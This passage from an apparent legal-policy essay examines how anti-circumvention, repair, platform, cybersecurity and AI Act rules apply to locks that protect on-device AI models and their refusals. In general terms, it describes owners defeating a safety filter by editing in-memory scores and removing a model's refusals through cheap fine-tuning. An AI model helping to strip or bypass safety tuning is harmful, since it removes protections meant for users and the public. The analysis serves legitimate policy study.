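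Makers can also turn to trade secret and contract law. But under US federal trade secret law, reverse engineering isn't an improper way to learn a secret, so someone who takes apart a lawfully bought phone may not have broken that law. A licence can forbid reverse engineering, but it binds only the person who agreed to it, not someone who later downloads the weights from a public website.

### European law and values in memory

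The European Union has two sets of anti-circumvention rules. Article 6 of the 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to ban the circumvention of effective technical measures and the tools for doing it. Article 7 of the Software Directive, which covers computer programs, is much narrower. It applies to people who distribute tools, or possess them for commercial purposes, when the tools' sole intended purpose is to get around a program's protection. It doesn't require member states to ban owners from circumventing that protection at home.

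It therefore matters whether a court would treat weights as a program, as another kind of work or as neither. The 2001 rules also cover databases that someone has invested heavily in compiling. A model's weights probably don't qualify as a database, because EU law defines one as a collection of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

A device that contains both software and other works can come under the broader rules. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules protected the lock on a games console, since games also include pictures and sound. But national courts must check whether the lock is proportionate, considering whether another measure would have interfered less with lawful uses and what people use the tool for bypassing the lock to do. A lock that protects one built-in model should pass this test more easily than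 an approval check that also stops owners from running harmless models.

*Sony v Datel*, which the Court decided in October 2024, involved the conduct most similar to altering a model while it runs. Datel sold software for Sony's portable PlayStation that changed the values a game had placed in the console's working memory, without changing the game's own code. For example, a player could get unlimited use of a speed boost that Sony's racing game normally restricted.

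The Court held that the Software Directive doesn't protect such variable values if they don't allow anyone to reproduce or recreate the program. The Directive protects source code and object code (the version the computer executes) because they express the program, whereas these values are only data in memory that the program uses while it runs.

An owner who lowered SafetyCore's score for an explicit image from 0.9 to 0.1 in memory, so that the filter let the image through, would be doing something very similar to what Datel's customers did. The same may be true of people who make a language model refuse less often by altering the intermediate results it calculates for each answer.

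*Sony v Datel* applies less well to the weights themselves, because they stay the same while the model runs and anyone who copies all of them can recreate the model. The Court also didn't decide whether a person may break a TEE to reach the values in memory. The ruling reduces what the maker can claim to own, which could weaken a circumvention claim, but it doesn't create a right to open the device.

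### Duties that limit a maker's lock

The EU's Right to Repair Directive bars manufacturers of phones and some other products from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs unless they have legitimate and objective reasons, which can include protecting intellectual property. Oregon's 2024 repair law goes further on one point by restricting "parts pairing", in which a device rejects or degrades a working replacement part because the manufacturer hasn't approved it.

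Neither law gives an owner a right to remove a model's refusals, but both matter for a model tied to a chip. If a repairer replaces the main board, the phone has a new key and can't open the old copy of the model. The maker would need a way to send a new copy to phones that independent shops have repaired, and an attacker might try to misuse that process.

The EU's Digital Markets Act is a more direct obstacle to an approval check. It requires the largest platform companies, including Apple and Google, to let people install apps and app stores from other companies. The platform companies may protect the integrity of the device and its operating system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. A phone maker could hardly justify rejecting every unapproved model on the ground that it might write something harmful, because harmful text doesn't endanger the phone.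 The argument would be different if a law required the check.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU from December 2027. Products must protect their data, programs and settings against modification "not authorised by the user". The Act doesn't ban locks that stop owners from altering models, but because this requirement lets the user decide which changes to allow, a maker can't easily cite it to justify such a lock.

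The same Act calls for makers to install security updates automatically where appropriate and to give users a clear and easy way to opt out. The opt-out helps people who want to schedule their updates, but it also lets an attacker keep a device on a version with a known flaw.

Software licences can impose duties too. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), a free software licence, was written partly in response to TiVo, whose video recorders used free software but would not run modified versions of it. A company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must supply the information needed to install modified versions, including any signing keys. It also gives up its legal power to forbid breaking the device's locks where forbidding it would interfere with the rights the licence grants.

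A model maker can usually avoid GPLv3. The Linux kernel in Android uses version 2, which lacks GPLv3's installation clause, and few makers release models under the GPL. GPLv3 also makes an exception for software that nobody, including the manufacturer, can change after manufacture. That exception could cover a chip with the weights built into its silicon, but not a phone that accepts signed updates.

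### Duties to install a lock

US copyright law doesn't generally require manufacturers to help protect other people's works. Section 1201 generally doesn't require a consumer device to respond to any particular protection measure, but it makes an exception for video recorders. Since 2000, sellers of new VHS recorders have had to include a specified technology that spoils copies of protected tapes.

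The text from the U.S. Copyright Office shows that Congress kept this requirement narrow. Congress named the technology, exempted professional and second-hand recorders, and limited which recordings could use it. Film companies could protect rented tapes, for example, but not ordinary free broadcasts. A law requiring approval checks for AI models would need similar decisions about old devices and acceptable uses. It would also be harder to write, because no existing technology can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

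US radio rules are closer to what an AI law might require. For devices that use certain 5 GHz Wi-Fi frequencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires security features that stop people from reprogramming the device to transmit outside its approved limits. Manufacturers can choose the method, and the rule mentions electronic signatures on software as one option.

Some manufacturers found it easiest to lock everything. TP-Link began blocking independently written software on its routers, although many owners used such software for features that had nothing to do with the radio. The FCC was separately investigating TP-Link over a setting that let owners exceed the power limits on some 2.4 GHz channels. In August 2016, the company agreed to pay $200,000 and to work with chip makers and the open-source community so that owners could again install other software on its routers while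 the radio stayed within its limits.

The settlement is encouraging because it separated the dangerous function from the rest of the device. A regulator could ask a phone maker to protect one capable model and leave other software alone. But a model's refusals are harder to separate than a Wi-Fi router's limits on frequency and power, which are easy to measure and can be put in a small part of the system. Refusals are mixed into the model's weights, and their quality depends on the request. A phone maker fined for every altered model would have a strong incentive to lock more of the device than the law intended.

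Recent proposals go beyond limits on radios. In the UK, an amendment proposed in the House of Lords to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill would require phones and tablets to have "tamper-proof system software" that prevents people from recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material. This would effectively mandate a protected AI filter, since a phone can't recognise new images by comparing them with a list of known ones. The filter would have to resist the phone's owner, but none of the TEE prototypes is claimed to do so if the owner tampers with the chip.

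In early 2026, legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills that would require 3D printers to recognise and refuse designs for guns and gun parts. New York's governor proposed a similar requirement. Recognising these designs is difficult because a printer receives shapes or movements, and a gun part can look much like an ordinary bracket or tube. The designer can also split a part in two or change its outline. A device would have much the same difficulties recognising a banned AI model, though the printer's task is simpler because it doesn't have to run thousands of unrelated apps.

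A law requiring manufacturers to install a lock could lead them to use better chips, because they would all bear the same cost and a careful company wouldn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. But the law wouldn't make the lock work. If legislators demand more than engineers can deliver, manufacturers may withdraw products, lock them down completely, or install a lock that passes inspection but doesn't stop a capable owner.

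### What the EU AI Act asks of someone who modifies a model

The EU AI Act places most duties on companies that provide AI. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model, with duties such as documenting it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

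Removing refusals is nowhere near that. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. If a maker trained a three-billion-weight phone model on ten trillion tokens, C would be about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 6 × 10²². Suppose an owner then fine-tunes it on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, three times over. That comes to 150,000 tokens and about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 22 million times too few to reach the threshold.

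The measure makes sense for deciding who should document a largely new model, but it is a poor measure of danger here because a tiny amount of training can undo the safety tuning. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the duties it places on users. An owner who alters a phone's chatbot at home would face practically no obligations, while a company that sells an altered model as part of a high-risk product, such as a medical device, could face much heavier ones.

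The Act also does not require the maker to lock the phone's model. Its duty to secure a model against theft applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the phone model in the example took about 1/55 of that.

### Tools that nobody admits to making

Anti-circumvention law works best against identifiable businesses with something to lose. Team Xecuter, for example, sold devices and software that let people run pirated games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. US prosecutors charged three people, and in 2022 a court sentenced one of them, Gary Bowser, a Canadian, to 40 months in prison. The law can also keep circumvention tools out of mainstream shops and app stores, which matters for owners who wouldn't know where else to find them.

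Companies abroad can keep operating for longer. SlySoft, the Antiguan company that broke the protection on Blu-ray discs, sold its software until it closed in 2016, and its developers resumed work within weeks under the name RedFox. Individual programmers can also be hard to convict. Norway prosecuted Jon Lech Johansen, one of the people behind the DVD program DeCSS, and its courts acquitted him twice because he had been entitled to play his own discs.

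Winning a case may achieve little when the people behind a site are anonymous. The Copyright Alliance reports that in May 2026 a New York court awarded publishers $19.5 million against Anna's Archive, a site that offers pirated books. No one defended the site, so the award was a default judgment, and the publishers still have to find someone who will pay it.

Copyright owners can instead pressure websites that host the tools. GitHub received more circumvention claims in 2025 than in any year since it began publishing the figures, mostly because of a few very large takedowns (Help Net Security, *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*, 2026). But in March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider isn't liable for its users' copyright infringement unless it intended to contribute. Perlmutter told senators that the decision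 "left a bit of a hole in the law" (Moreno, *Copyright Chief Says Cox Ruling Merits Congressional Action*, 2026).

The ruling concerns infringement, and the separate ban on providing circumvention tools remains in force. Hosts can still remove files when someone complains, but if weights aren't copyrighted, a maker that finds its leaked model online may have no valid copyright complaint to send.

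Takedowns should do more to protect a model's integrity than its secrecy. A program that alters the model on a locked phone needs maintenance, since each update to the phone may break it, and owners have to be able to find the new version. Every takedown interrupts the program's maintenance and distribution, leaving some owners with a tool that no longer works. Leaked weights remain usable without maintenance, and an anonymous person has to upload them only once.
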